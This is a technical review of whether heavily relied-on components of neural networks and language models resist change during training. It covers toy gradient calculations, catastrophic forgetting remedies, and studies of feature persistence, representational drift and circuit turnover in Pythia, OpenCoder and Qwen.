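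Real networks have less freedom for other reasons too. In layers with nonlinear neurons, *R* can't be any matrix. The exact symmetries that *Flat oceans* (2026) lists are reordering the neurons and, for some activation functions, multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number. In a transformer, components in many later layers may use the same direction in the residual stream, and all of them would have to adjust if it changed. The equation also shows only that the code can change without raising the loss. If the old function is already optimal, the loss has no slope along such a change, so noise or a new task has to start it.

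Entrenchment could protect a part's function while leaving its code free to change. A study would have to measure both the function and the code to detect both the protection and the change.

### When resistance should still appear

Some resistance should remain when training still includes the old data. As an illustration, take one weight at its optimum for the old task, and add a new task to the training loss with a small weighting ε. If the weight moves by Δ, the old loss rises by about ½*h*Δ², where *h* is its curvature. The new loss changes by about *g*Δ, where *g* is its slope. The total, ½*h*Δ² + ε*g*Δ, is lowest where *h*Δ + ε*g* = 0, so

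Δ = −ε*g*/*h*

With ε = 0.1 and *g* = 1, a weight with curvature 100 moves by 0.001 and one with curvature 1 moves by 0.1. The old loss acts like a spring that is stiffer for weights the old task is more sensitive to.

Researchers have measured a similar quantity for whole components. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) describes a component's susceptibility as its first-order response to giving some of the data more weight, and *Structural Inference* (2025) measured it for each attention head in a small language model. Susceptibilities could be used to predict how much each component will change before any further training is done.

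Dependents can make a module more resistant to change by increasing the curvature of the loss with respect to its output. Suppose a module outputs a single number, and each of *n* dependents multiplies it by a weight *w*. If the loss is half the sum of the dependents' squared errors, the curvature is *nw*². Sixteen dependents with weights of 1 give a curvature of 16, but so does one dependent with a weight of 4. The curvature reflects how heavily the network relies on the module, which depends on the weights as well as the number of dependents.

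The number of dependents also matters less, or not at all, in some situations. The table uses the same toy model, with ε = 0.1, *g* = 1, and the module's output and all dependents' weights starting at 1.

| Situation | Quantity | 1 dependent | 4 dependents | 16 dependents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependents fixed, new task affects only the module | Final shift | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Dependents fixed, new task requires the same change from each of them | Final shift | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
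| Dependents free to adapt, new task affects only the module | Starting speed, relative to a module with no dependents | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/17 |
| Old data gone | Starting speed, relative to a module with no dependents | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, more dependents stiffen the spring but also increase the slope of the new loss, and the two effects cancel. A part with many dependents should therefore resist a change that suits few of them, but not one that suits them all.

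The third row gives the strongest support for the idea that the number of dependents matters in itself. The module can change without harming the old task if each dependent lowers its weight as the module's output rises. For every unit the module moves up, *n* other weights must move down one unit each. Only 1/(*n* + 1) of the slope's effect on the module lies along this path, so the module moves at that fraction of the speed, but there is no limit on how far it can eventually go. This assumes plain gradient descent with one learning rate and an old loss much steeper than the new one. The Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's steps, could give a different ratio.

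Without the old data, the term *h*Δ disappears and nothing pulls the weight back. Moving a weight by 1 raises the old loss by 50 if its curvature is 100, and by 0.5 if its curvature is 1. Heavy reliance on a weight then makes changing it more damaging but doesn't prevent the change.

This problem has a long history under the name catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, tried to solve it by adding the missing spring artificially. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

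Σ (λ/2) *Fᵢ* (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θ*ᵢ is its value after the old task, and λ sets the overall strength. *Fᵢ* is the weight's Fisher information, which equals the curvature of the old loss near a minimum. The best compromise shifts each weight by −*g*/(λ*Fᵢ*), the same formula as before with 1/λ in place of ε.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a series of tasks in which a network classified handwritten digits with their pixels scrambled in a different order for each task. With plain gradient descent, the network quickly forgot the old tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the new task well. EWC, which penalizes changes more for weights that mattered more to the old tasks, let the network learn the new task while retaining the old ones. When agents learned ten Atari games in turn, those without EWC never learned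 to play more than one. The need for EWC suggests that a weight's importance to old tasks does little by itself to protect it from change during later training.

The other remedy is replay, which keeps examples of old tasks in the training data. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, compared replay with EWC. Under strong EWC, an image classifier's internal code for the first task hardly changed, but the network learned later tasks poorly. Under replay, it learned the new tasks and could still do the old ones, while the code steadily changed. A recurrent network that learned 18 tasks with replay scored at least 95% on almost every old task at every stage, yet its final activity on the probe task correlated at only 0.59 with its original activity. As the two derivations suggest, replay preserved performance on old tasks but allowed the internal code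 to change.

Si and Qin also added a penalty for changing the old code during replay. The stronger the penalty, the less accurately the network learned new tasks. They point out that the penalty could have restricted learning for other reasons, so the result doesn't prove that new learning needs the old code to change.

### What a study would have to measure

A heavily used part could change less for many reasons besides dependence, so a correlation between use and stability is weak evidence of entrenchment. A convincing study would first have to measure dependence before the change, without using any information about how much the part later changes. Stecher and colleagues did the reverse, selecting features that had persisted through pretraining and then removing them from the finished model. The persistent features mattered more than similar ones that hadn't persisted. But other parts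 may have come to depend on them because they lasted, so the result doesn't show that dependence made them last.

"Change" also needs at least four separate measures. The last column shows why, using the example of a layer in which some neurons swap positions and all the connections are adjusted to match.

| What changes | How to measure it | Result when neurons swap places |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Distance between the old and new weights at each position | Large change |
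| Firing pattern | Correlation between a neuron's old and new activations on the same inputs | Large change |
| Membership | Overlap between the old and new sets of neurons doing a job | Can fall sharply |
| Function | What the layer contributes to the output, tested by intervention | No change |

These measures also give different results in real models. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that in Pythia-1B, the leading attention head for matching verbs to their subjects changed after the behaviour had settled. According to *Utility-based Perturbed Gradient Descent* (2023), when a network's weights all start at the same value, training can alter them but has little ability to change the network's function, because its neurons keep computing the same thing.

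A study also needs to measure how much a part appears to change when no training has happened between tests. Wilam (2026) does this well in *Representational drift in a code model*. Wilam tracked which neurons responded most to each of 169 pieces of Python grammar and built-in names during the pretraining of OpenCoder-1.5B, testing every checkpoint twice with two sets of prompts built to the same design. The two sets of neurons found for each item overlapped by only about 84%, so a 16% turnover between checkpoints would not be evidence of change.

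Uneven spacing between checkpoints can also mislead. In Wilam's first analysis, twelve constructs seemed to settle at the same late point in training because the checkpoints near the end were closer together, which made the sets measured at them look more alike. Rates of change are comparable only over equal stretches of training. A brief fluctuation that later reverses shouldn't count as lasting change either, and *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) recommends measuring over long periods, with as many measurements as possible.

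A study that finds no effect of dependence should show that it could have detected one. Wilam inserted artificial settling points into the data, and the analysis detected over 99% of the abrupt ones but none of the gradual ones placed at 1 trillion tokens or later. A study of entrenchment could similarly take a copy of its data, make the changes in heavily used parts smaller, and check how large the difference has to be before the analysis detects it.

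The comparison itself should be between components that are alike in other respects:

- **Layer.** In Si and Qin's image classifiers, later layers changed faster than earlier ones. Early layers have more computation built on them, but they also hold more general-purpose features, so the comparison should be within a layer.
- **Age.** *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) describes how gradient descent can gradually sharpen the loss landscape, even for new tasks. Old parts may therefore be hard to change whether or not anything depends on them. Falling learning rates have a similar effect on anything measured late in training.
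- **Norm.** A small sideways step turns a weight vector of length 10 only a tenth as far as one of length 1, so large vectors look more stable when the measure is direction.
- **Firing rate.** A neuron that rarely activates on the new data gets little training signal from it.
- **Gradient size.** A part may stay the same because the new task has no use for changing it.

For the last control, the gradient should be that of the new task alone, measured just before the change. The gradient of the total loss also includes the old task's pull back toward the earlier weights, which is how dependents would resist change, so controlling for it would remove the effect being studied. Controlling for norm could do the same if having more dependents makes a component's weights grow, so a study should report its results with and without that control.

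In Wilam's data, neurons that belonged to more of the 169 sets moved in and out of them slightly less (rank correlation −0.175), which is the direction entrenchment predicts. But Wilam did not control for other differences between neurons, and belonging to many sets isn't the same as having many dependents.

### An experiment with 1, 4 and 16 dependents

Matching can only deal with differences that researchers think to measure. A stronger test would give identical parts different numbers of dependents and then try to change them. It could use a small network and tasks like Skriloff's:

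1. Train a module to compute a yes-or-no function *f* of seven bits. The module outputs one number, whose sign gives the answer. Copy the trained module into three networks.
2. Give each network 16 outputs, each a small network that has to combine the value of *f* with an extra bit of its own. In the three networks, 1, 4 or 16 of the outputs get the value of *f* from the module, and the rest are handed the correct value. Train the outputs with the module frozen until they are all equally accurate.
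3. Replace the module's number with its average and record how much each output suffers. This measures dependence before anything changes.
4. Unfreeze the module and alter its target to a function that differs from *f* on 32 of the 128 possible inputs. Keep training the outputs on their original tasks, which still need *f*.

Since the three modules are exact copies, they have the same age, norm, firing rates and new-task gradient when the target changes, and differ only in their dependents. The outputs also have their own weights, which avoids what *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights* (2026) calls weight entanglement. In an ordinary network, training one component can harm another because they share weights, even if neither uses the other's results.

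The outputs and the module's new target now conflict. The sign of the module's number has to change on 32 inputs, so the outputs can recover *f* only if the module marks those inputs another way, such as by the size of the number, and the outputs learn to use the mark. The matrix equation allows this kind of change of code.

Researchers would then record three results. The first is the number of training steps until the module gives the new answer on all 32 altered inputs, with a fixed limit in case it never does. The second is the damage to the old tasks, averaged over the outputs that use the module, because the total would be larger with 16 outputs even if the damage to each were the same. The third is reversion, which is how many of the 32 answers return to their original values, and how quickly, when researchers drop the new target and continue training on the old tasks.

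A fourth copy of the module with no dependents would show how it behaves without a restoring force. A new network learning *f* would be a useful comparison for reversion. Networks usually relearn an old task faster than they first learned it, but *On consequences of finetuning on data with highly discriminative features* (2023) reports a case where relearning was slower. An image classifier trained on ordinary pictures, then on oversimplified versions of them, then on the ordinary ones again did worse in the last stage than a new network given the same amount of training. Slow reversion could therefore come from general damage to the network's ability to learn.

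There are three explanations to separate. Under entrenchment, a part resists change because many others depend on it. Under continued usefulness, it resists because the training loss still rewards what it does, and the number of dependents matters only if it raises the total loss at stake. Under mere age, it resists because it has been training for a long time. Changing the conditions separates them:

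| Comparison | Entrenchment | Continued usefulness | Mere age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 dependents against 1, each with full weight in the loss | 16 change more slowly, with less damage to each output | Same prediction as entrenchment | No difference |
| 16 against 1, with their total weight in the loss held equal | 16 still change more slowly | No difference | No difference |
| 16 against 1, with the old tasks dropped from training | No difference in speed | No difference in speed | No difference in speed |
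| 16 against 1, new target dropped and old tasks kept at full weight | 16 revert faster | 16 revert faster | No difference |
| Module trained ten times longer before copying, same dependents | No difference | No difference | Older module changes and reverts more slowly |

In the first row, "16 change more slowly" refers to the module with 16 dependents, and the rows below use the same shorthand. The second row is the most informative because only entrenchment predicts a difference there. To hold the total weight equal, the researchers would divide each dependent output's contribution to the loss by the number of outputs that use the module. Step 3 would check whether removing the module then did the same total harm in all three networks.

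Even a difference in the second row would not establish the mechanism. In the toy model, dependents that are free to adapt slow the module's change because they all have to change with it. If that explains the difference, it should disappear when the researchers freeze the outputs and repeat the comparison, because frozen outputs with equal total weight should pull the module back equally hard, however many there are.

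The third row follows from both Wimsatt's argument and the calculus, since selection can't protect a part if nothing penalises the failure of its dependents. If the module with 16 dependents still changed more slowly without that penalty, none of the three explanations would account for it. Slow change with fast reversion would be good evidence of a restoring force from the old tasks, while slow change in both directions would suggest that the module had become hard to train. If the module didn't revert but the network still performed the old tasks accurately, that would suggest that the outputs had adapted to a new code.

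The researchers would need to repeat the whole procedure with perhaps 20 different modules. The noise unit would be how much the results vary between copies that have the same number of dependents but are trained on the data in a different order.

Attaching the outputs to a finished module keeps the compared modules identical until their target changes, but it misses any effect that dependents have on a part while both are forming. In ordinary training, a part with more dependents might develop larger weights or a more robust code. A second version of the experiment could train the module and outputs together from the start, but the modules would then already differ when their target changed.

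A positive result in a small network would show that the number of dependents can matter under gradient descent, but would leave open whether it does in a language model. For the closest equivalent in a language model, researchers could fine-tune copies of one checkpoint on 1, 4 or 16 tasks that all use the same existing component. They could then check by ablation that the tasks rely on the component, and train every copy to change what it does.

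## Do heavily used parts stay the same during pretraining?

Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers, but both can be right because they tracked different things. Stecher and colleagues tracked what features respond to. In each of two small Pythia models, they found about 50 features that mostly formed in the first 1% of pretraining and then lasted, and removing these features hurt the model's performance. Wilam tracked which neurons respond most to a piece of Python grammar, and found that these neurons keep changing throughout pretraining, even as the model comes to rely more on whichever ones respond most at the time.

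### Features that last

Stecher and colleagues treated two features at consecutive checkpoints as the same feature if their activations on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. They called a feature persistent if an unbroken chain of matches covered at least four of the six checkpoints after the start of training (steps 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). Pythia-160M had 51 persistent features, about 2% of those active at the end, and Pythia-410M had 49.

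37 of the 51 features and 29 of the 49 already existed at step 1,000. The selection rule partly guarantees an early start, because a feature that appeared after step 40,000 could not have covered four checkpoints. When the researchers required all six checkpoints, every remaining feature in the smaller model existed by step 1,000, which they took as a sign that the rule was not producing the result. But the stricter rule guarantees that result, because a feature present at all six checkpoints must be present at the first.

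They then removed all the persistent features at once from the four layers they had studied, and did the same with each of two control groups of about the same size. One group contained broad features that had not persisted, and the other contained narrow features. A feature covers another if it is active on a large share of the tokens that activate the other. Broad features cover at least ten others, and narrow features cover none. The table gives the rise in loss in nats, with 95% intervals. After a rise of 1 nat, the model typically assigns the correct token about 37% of its previous probability.

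| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the smaller model, the first two intervals overlap between 0.51 and 0.90, so the difference may be due to chance. The larger model shows a clear difference between persistent and non-persistent features. But its narrow features mattered more than broad ones that had not persisted. The order was reversed in the smaller model, so breadth doesn't consistently predict reliance.

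Nearly all of the damage in the smaller model came from removing 19 persistent features that were hard to interpret, many of which responded to encoding errors or to fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. Removing these 19 did 0.91 nats of damage, with a very wide interval of 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the other 32, which responded to things like discourse markers and word endings, did 0.001 nats of damage. Stecher and colleagues say that their result holds even without the byte-level features, but removing the remaining features did no measurable damage. Unless backups compensated for their removal, the model hardly relied on those 32 features, so something other than reliance must have kept them in place through training.

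One possible explanation is how widely a feature fires. Among features present at step 1,000 in the smaller model, 43% of the quarter with the broadest firing patterns survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. A feature that fires in many contexts gets a training signal from more of the text and is easier to match between checkpoints. The study included features that fired on as little as 0.5% of the sample, or 100 tokens, and a correlation based on so few active tokens is easily disturbed. The researchers matched the non-persistent group to the persistent one on layer and broad category, but not on how often each feature fired.

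At step 1,000, the persistent features' firing patterns already correlated strongly with their final ones, but their output directions were almost unrelated to the final directions and kept turning for the rest of training. When the researchers put the old directions back into each finished model and changed nothing else, the loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, slightly more than when they removed the features altogether. Later layers had evidently come to depend on the new directions, as one would expect if a part and its dependents can change their encoding together.

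Some of the turning may come from the autoencoders, however, because the researchers trained a new one at every checkpoint. Comparing two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint would show how much of it does. The increases in loss also can't be read as shares of a total. In the smaller model, restoring the old input weights raised the loss by 0.58 nats and restoring the old output directions raised it by 0.96. These add up to 1.54 nats, far more than the 0.90 from full removal. An outdated direction removes the right information and also adds misleading information.

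Two other results bear on whether dependence made these features last. In the smaller model, removing them generally harmed performance more as training went on. Most of them therefore existed before the model relied on them so heavily, which suggests that some of the reliance resulted from their persistence. The share of active features that fell under the persistent ones in the hierarchy also grew, from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end of training. Stecher and colleagues describe this as the persistent features recruiting new ones, but the links in their hierarchy only record that features are active on the same tokens, not that the narrower features use the broader ones' output.

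In the last layer of Pythia-160M, no feature met the standard for persistence. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features there fell from 612 to 39, while the model's loss kept improving. Training the autoencoder on ten times as much data still yielded only 38 at the end. No later layers depend on the last layer, so entrenchment would predict the least resistance to change there. But the collapse happened in only one model, and the deepest layer studied in Pythia-410M did not show it.

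### Neurons that keep changing

Neuroscientists call it representational drift when the set of neurons carrying some information gradually changes while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Wilam looked for the equivalent in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, at 35 checkpoints between 4 billion and 2 trillion training tokens. The learning rate was constant over this period.

For each of the 169 Python constructs, Wilam compared how strongly each neuron responded to the construct's token in its proper role with how strongly it responded to the same token elsewhere, such as "for" in a loop and "for" in a comment. The 5% of neurons with the largest difference (7,373 of 147,456) are the construct's carriers.

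Wilam subtracts from every change in this list the 16% turnover that a second set of prompts produces without any training. For example, if 46% of a construct's carriers are gone after 25,000 steps, the change beyond noise is 30 percentage points. Over gaps of 20,000–30,000 steps, the median change beyond noise fell from 40 points at 84 billion tokens to 30 near the end of training. The change kept slowing, but no construct's carriers stopped changing.

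Wilam tested the settling rule by adding artificial settling points to the real curves of change at five dates from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, with 338 trials for each date. The rule produced no false alarms in 338 unaltered curves. Given the detection rates, this result rules out abrupt settling at any of those dates and gradual settling before about 500 billion tokens. Carriers that settled gradually after that would look the same as carriers that never settled.

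The model's behaviour did settle. Wilam followed 24 measurements of loss at positions where the grammar of 16 constructs constrains what comes next, such as the colon at the end of a line that opens a loop. Fifteen fell between 4 billion and 84 billion tokens, the first 4% of training. Over the remaining 96%, 20 stayed flat, 4 rose and none fell.

Reliance seems to have grown in the meantime. Removing a construct's current carriers did more damage than removing an equally large random set, by a median of 0.06 nats at 4 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end. The evidence for growth is stronger before 84 billion tokens than after. The number of constructs whose carriers mattered more than every one of 320 random sets rose from 2 at the first checkpoint to 8 at 84 billion tokens, but was still 8 at the end, and the intervals for the last two medians overlap heavily (0.03–0.66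 and 0.10–0.70).

Only 14% of the neurons that were carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end of pretraining. Removing the old set from the finished model raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing a random set, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.42, so the old set may have mattered no more than any other neurons. Even as the carriers changed, information about whether a construct was present stayed available in the model's activations, and a simple classifier could detect it with at least 99.8% median accuracy at the three checkpoints tested.

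However, when a neuron left a construct's set, it came back later 57% of the time, compared with 17% for matched neurons that were also outside the set at that moment. Half of the absences lasted at most 10,000 steps, but the complete set never reassembled. There seems to be a stable pool of suitable neurons, with different ones carrying the construct at different times. If so, the pool may be a better unit for measuring resistance to change than any single neuron.

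Some of the change was also in a consistent direction. OpenCoder has one token for "for" at the start of an unindented line and another for an indented one. The overlap between the two tokens' carriers was 44% of the maximum possible at the first checkpoint and 59% at the last. The overlap rose for all twelve constructs of this kind, so the model was gradually treating each construct's two tokens more alike.

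Wilam also tested fairly directly whether reliance keeps a part still, by measuring how far the weights in layer 12 moved. If each training step moved a weight by about 0.0003, the learning rate, and the steps were independent, then *D* steps would move it about 0.0003 × √*D*, or 0.03 after 10,000 steps. The weights moved 65% of the predicted distance over 20,000–30,000 steps early in training and 30% late in training, so successive steps increasingly cancelled out. But the carriers' weights moved as far as those of random neurons in the same layer, to within 1.4%.

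This is evidence against the idea that heavily used weights stay the same, but it is not very strong. Optimisers like Adam give each weight steps of a similar size, whatever the size of its gradient, which tends to equalise how far the weights move. (OpenCoder's developers did not say which optimiser they used.) The random neurons were also a poor comparison group. By the end of training, only 11% of neurons belonged to none of the carrier sets, so most of the random neurons must have been carriers of something else.

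Wilam doesn't settle on a cause for the drift. One theory, worked out for two-layer networks, is that training noise moves weights in directions that don't affect the loss, and that this drift is slower for inputs the network sees often. But in OpenCoder, how often a construct appeared had almost no relation to how fast its carriers changed. The explanation that fits best is that many sets of neurons can do the same job and noise moves the model among them, but this doesn't explain why the change keeps slowing at a constant learning rate. The carriers changed more slowly in a side branch of training where the developers lowered the learning rate, but the developers changed the data at the same time.

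### A circuit that changes heads

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, published in October 2026, shows a replacement of this kind inside a known circuit. The task is to choose "is" or "are" after a phrase like "The key to the cabinet". Pythia-1B had learned the task by step 2,000, when its accuracy was 99.0%, and it still scored 94.8% at the end of pretraining.

A few attention heads carry the subject's grammatical number to the position where the model predicts the verb. The researchers scored each head on two tests. In the first, they replaced the head's output with its average and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb disappeared. In the second, they inserted the head's output from a sentence with the opposite number and measured how far the preference moved towards the other verb. The table gives the lower of the two scores. The last column shows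 how many of the top-ranked neurons at the subject's position were needed to score at least 50% together on both tests.

| Training step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 13, head 7 | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | under 4% | 555 |
| 5,000 | 51% | 12% | 83 |
| 8,000 | 43% | 22% | 42 |
| 18,000 | 25% | 41% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 9% | 55% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 4% | 67% | 31 |

The main transport role therefore passed from one head to another long after the model had learned the task. The researchers used a version of path patching to find which head the neurons on either side worked with. Most neurons connected to the layer-15 head early in training, some used both heads in the middle, and most connected to the layer-13 head by the end. The layer-15 head lost its role even though other components were using its output, and those components switched to the layer-13 head as it became available.

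The leading head changed during pretraining in six of ten copies of Pythia-410M trained with different random seeds. The top three heads changed in all ten.

The neurons at the subject's position look more stable than the heads. Of the 31 needed at the end of training in Pythia-1B, 29 were also in the set of 41 at step 50,000. But this overlap is measured relative to the smaller set, so it ignores neurons that dropped out, as at least 524 of the original 555 did. These results are consistent with entrenchment, which would predict more stability in the neurons that detect number than in the heads that depend on them. The support is weak, though, because the study judged the heads by which one ranked first and the neurons by their membership in a shrinking set.

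Even a small, long-lasting set of neurons can disappear. Two of the ten smaller models had sudden rises in loss during training. One of them kept its ability to match verbs to subjects, but the 30 neurons it needed for this at the end included none of the 12 it had needed at step 50,000.

In an earlier study of Pythia, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of turnover on other tasks. A name-mover head in Pythia-160M acquired its role after 4 billion tokens and abruptly lost it at 30 billion, while the model kept doing the task. They also measured how much of the performance on the indirect-object task depended on each of three steps, such as name movers using the output of S-inhibition heads. These shares stayed roughly constant after the circuit had formed. But the researchers identified the heads afresh at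 each checkpoint, so this result shows that some heads always filled each role, though not necessarily the same ones. Circuits in larger models kept more of the same components.

Parts can play different roles before a circuit matures. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that Pythia-160M preferred the correct name on only 32% of indirect-object prompts at step 2,000, although its general prediction loss was still falling. A group of heads was copying the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. The model later came to depend on the position of that name's second mention, which had misled it at step 2,000. Replacing the residual stream there with random values raised the correct name's margin by 0.92 at step 2,000 but lowered it by 4.13 at the end of training.

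At step 2,000, the head that later suppresses the repeated name gave the name's second mention less than 1% of its attention. Dahiya and Blondin copied that head's final weights into the early model and did the same in two larger models. This change alone produced 35–68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring. The final weights could not have worked so well if every direction the head uses had turned, after the early checkpoint, as far as the outputs of Stecher and colleagues' persistent features did. Either some directions settle much sooner than others, or the separately trained autoencoders exaggerate how far the features' outputs turn.

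Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, compared turnover in OLMo-7B, an ordinary transformer, and OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only 8 of the 64 small MLPs, or experts, in each layer. For each checkpoint, they listed the 1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to recalling 906 facts and other associations.

| Model | Neurons shared by the last two lists | Performance lost when removing the top 1% |
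|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 9% | about 96% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | about 61% | about 35% |

The first column converts the Jaccard indexes that Wang and colleagues report, 4.9% and 44.2%, into shares of each list. The list of top neurons changed faster in the model that relied on them more, the opposite of what we would expect if reliance protected them. But the two models also differed in architecture, training data and length of training, and no one measured how much the lists would vary without any training.

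*Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) reports much earlier stability. The task was to complete "The courier delivered the package to the" with a destination and "The courier delivered the package with the" with an instrument. In Pythia-1B, the most important components appeared to stabilise at step 128 for instruments and locations, step 5,000 for times, and step 50,000 for beneficiaries.

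The 128-step figure probably reflects the spacing problem that Wilam had to correct, since checkpoints that early are at most a few hundred steps apart. Tigges and colleagues also warn that circuits found while a model still performs a task poorly are generally not meaningful. Aljaafari and colleagues themselves found that the circuits kept changing until the end of training.

### Do the findings conflict?

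A feature in the residual stream can receive contributions from many neurons. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to a feature's score whenever the text is inside a loop. If six of them stop responding and six others start, the score is still 10 and the feature fires in the same places. Wilam's method would record 60% turnover, while Stecher and colleagues' method would record a perfect match. Neither study made both measurements on the same model, so this explanation is untested.

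The two studies also use different standards for stability, so the same amount of change could count as persistence in one and drift in the other. Stecher and colleagues would count two firing patterns with a correlation of 0.5 as one stable feature, although such patterns share only 25% of their variance. Wilam found that about 54% of a construct's carriers remained after 20,000–30,000 steps late in OpenCoder's training, and counted this as continuing change.

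The two studies also sampled differently. Stecher and colleagues picked out the features that had lasted, about 2% of those active at the end, so their results reveal little about what happens to a typical feature. Wilam chose the constructs without knowing whether their carriers would settle. Wilam's first checkpoint, at 4.2 billion tokens, also comes after most of the persistent Pythia features had formed, since step 1,000 in Pythia is about 2.1 billion tokens.

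These studies suggest that functions often persist while the components that perform them change. Pythia kept matching verbs to subjects after the attention head that contributed most to the task changed, and OpenCoder kept predicting Python correctly with different neurons. This pattern holds best after a function has matured, since the early indirect-object circuit did something quite different from the later one.

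But a function can persist without being entrenched. Loops and plural subjects appear throughout the training text, so continued usefulness could explain these results just as well. The table shows how far each study meets the requirements for distinguishing entrenchment from continued usefulness.

| Study | Did it measure reliance before the change? | Did it measure noise? | Did it compare parts with more and fewer dependents? |
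|---|---|---|---|
| Stecher and colleagues | No, it chose features after they had lasted | It repeated the counts with other seeds, but that doesn't give the noise for a single feature | No, it compared persistent features with non-persistent ones |
| Wilam | Yes, for 16 constructs | Yes, and it tested the power to detect settling | Only indirectly, through random neurons and the number of carrier sets a neuron belongs to |
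| *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* | Yes, at each checkpoint | No, but it repeated the analysis on ten seeds | No |
| Tigges and colleagues | Yes, at each checkpoint | No | No |

The other studies of pretraining didn't compare matched components with different numbers of dependents either. The results therefore count against a strong version of the theory, in which heavy reliance is enough to keep a component in its role, but they leave open whether heavily used components change somewhat less than others.

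Existing checkpoints could help answer that. Researchers could ablate small groups of neurons in OpenCoder's checkpoint at 84 billion tokens and record how many constructs each group affects and how strongly. They could then match groups that differ in these effects but have the same layer, weight norm and firing rate, and follow them through the remaining 96% of training. Because neurons often leave and return, the analysis should measure how much of the time each group performs its original function, not only whether it does so at the end.

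## Does fine-tuning change heavily used parts less?

During pretraining, the data stay much the same, so a useful part usually stays useful. Fine-tuning switches to narrower data, often with none of the old data mixed in. In the toy calculations, heavy use did not protect a weight from change when the old data were absent. The parts that depend on a given part could protect it only if the new task needs them too.

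A component may stay the same during fine-tuning because it resisted change, because training on the new task did not push it to change, or because the new task needed it unchanged. Two measurements before fine-tuning would help separate these explanations.

| Explanation of a stable component | Would changing its function help the new task? | Would removing it harm the new task? |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | Yes | Yes or no |
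| Lack of pressure | No | No |
| Continued usefulness | No | Yes |

The new task's gradient provides an estimated answer to the first question, and ablation provides an answer to the second. If entrenchment causes the resistance, the component should also change less than similar components with fewer dependents.

### A test on attention heads

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, came closest to testing whether important components change less. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 36 layers of 16 heads, to answer science questions. They used supervised fine-tuning for one, which trains a model to reproduce correct answers, and reinforcement learning for the other, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the correct ones more likely.

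To find the heads responsible for chemistry answers, they learned a mask over all the heads:

1. Take two versions of a question that call for different answers, for example because they name different molecules.
2. Give each head a mask value *m* between 0 and 1. Run the model on the first version, but replace each head's output with (1 − *m*) times that output plus *m* times its output on the second version.
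3. Leave the model's weights alone and train only the mask values. The loss is −log P(target answer) + λ Σ *m*, so it rewards switching to the target answer while using few heads.
4. Gradually push the values towards 0 or 1. The heads that end up near 1 form the circuit.

The researchers did this separately for the original model and both trained versions. A head's mask shift is its new mask value minus its original one. Its necessity is how much the log-probability of the answer falls when they disrupt the head.

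A head's necessity in the original model had a correlation of −0.125 with its mask shift after supervised fine-tuning (p = 0.12), and 0.022 after reinforcement learning. Neither result supports the idea that training changes important heads less than other heads, or more.

The mask shift is signed, however, so it records whether a head gained or lost a role and not how much it changed. Suppose two important heads shift by +0.5 and −0.5, and two unimportant ones don't shift at all. The correlation is zero although only the important heads changed. Also, heads with mask values that start near 1 can only go down, which would push the correlation below zero if necessary heads tend to have high mask values. The absolute value of the shift would be a better measure.

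The test also seems to have covered only some of the 576 heads. A correlation of −0.125 with p = 0.12 implies a sample of about 155 heads, and with all 576 the p-value would have been about 0.003. With 155 heads, the 95% interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.03, so the test could have missed a modest relationship.

A mask value also doesn't measure a head's weights. It can fall because another head has taken over its function, or stay the same while the head and its dependents change how they encode information in matching ways. The circuit is used for the kind of question the model was learning to answer, so many of its heads were presumably useful for the new task, and stability in those heads would not have been evidence that they resist change.

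*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) also found no sign that important heads are more stable. Within layers, the correlation between a head's stability and the harm from ablating it was small and mostly negative. But stability there means how consistently a head reappears when researchers train the same architecture again, not whether it survives further training.

### How much of the circuit survived?

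Rojas Nunez and colleagues report that 52% of the heads in the original circuit remained in the circuit after supervised fine-tuning, and 68% after reinforcement learning. But the original circuit contained 297 of the model's heads, about half, so two unrelated circuits of this size would share many heads by chance.

| Training | Heads in the new circuit | Share of original circuit kept | Share expected by chance | Heads kept beyond chance |
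|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 265 | 52% | 46% | about 18 |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 68% | 51% | about 49 |

The chance figures assume that circuits are spread evenly through the layers, so the true excess over chance may be smaller. There is also no estimate of how well two masks learned on the same model would agree. If they shared only 75% of their heads, an overlap of 68% would mean that hardly anything had changed.

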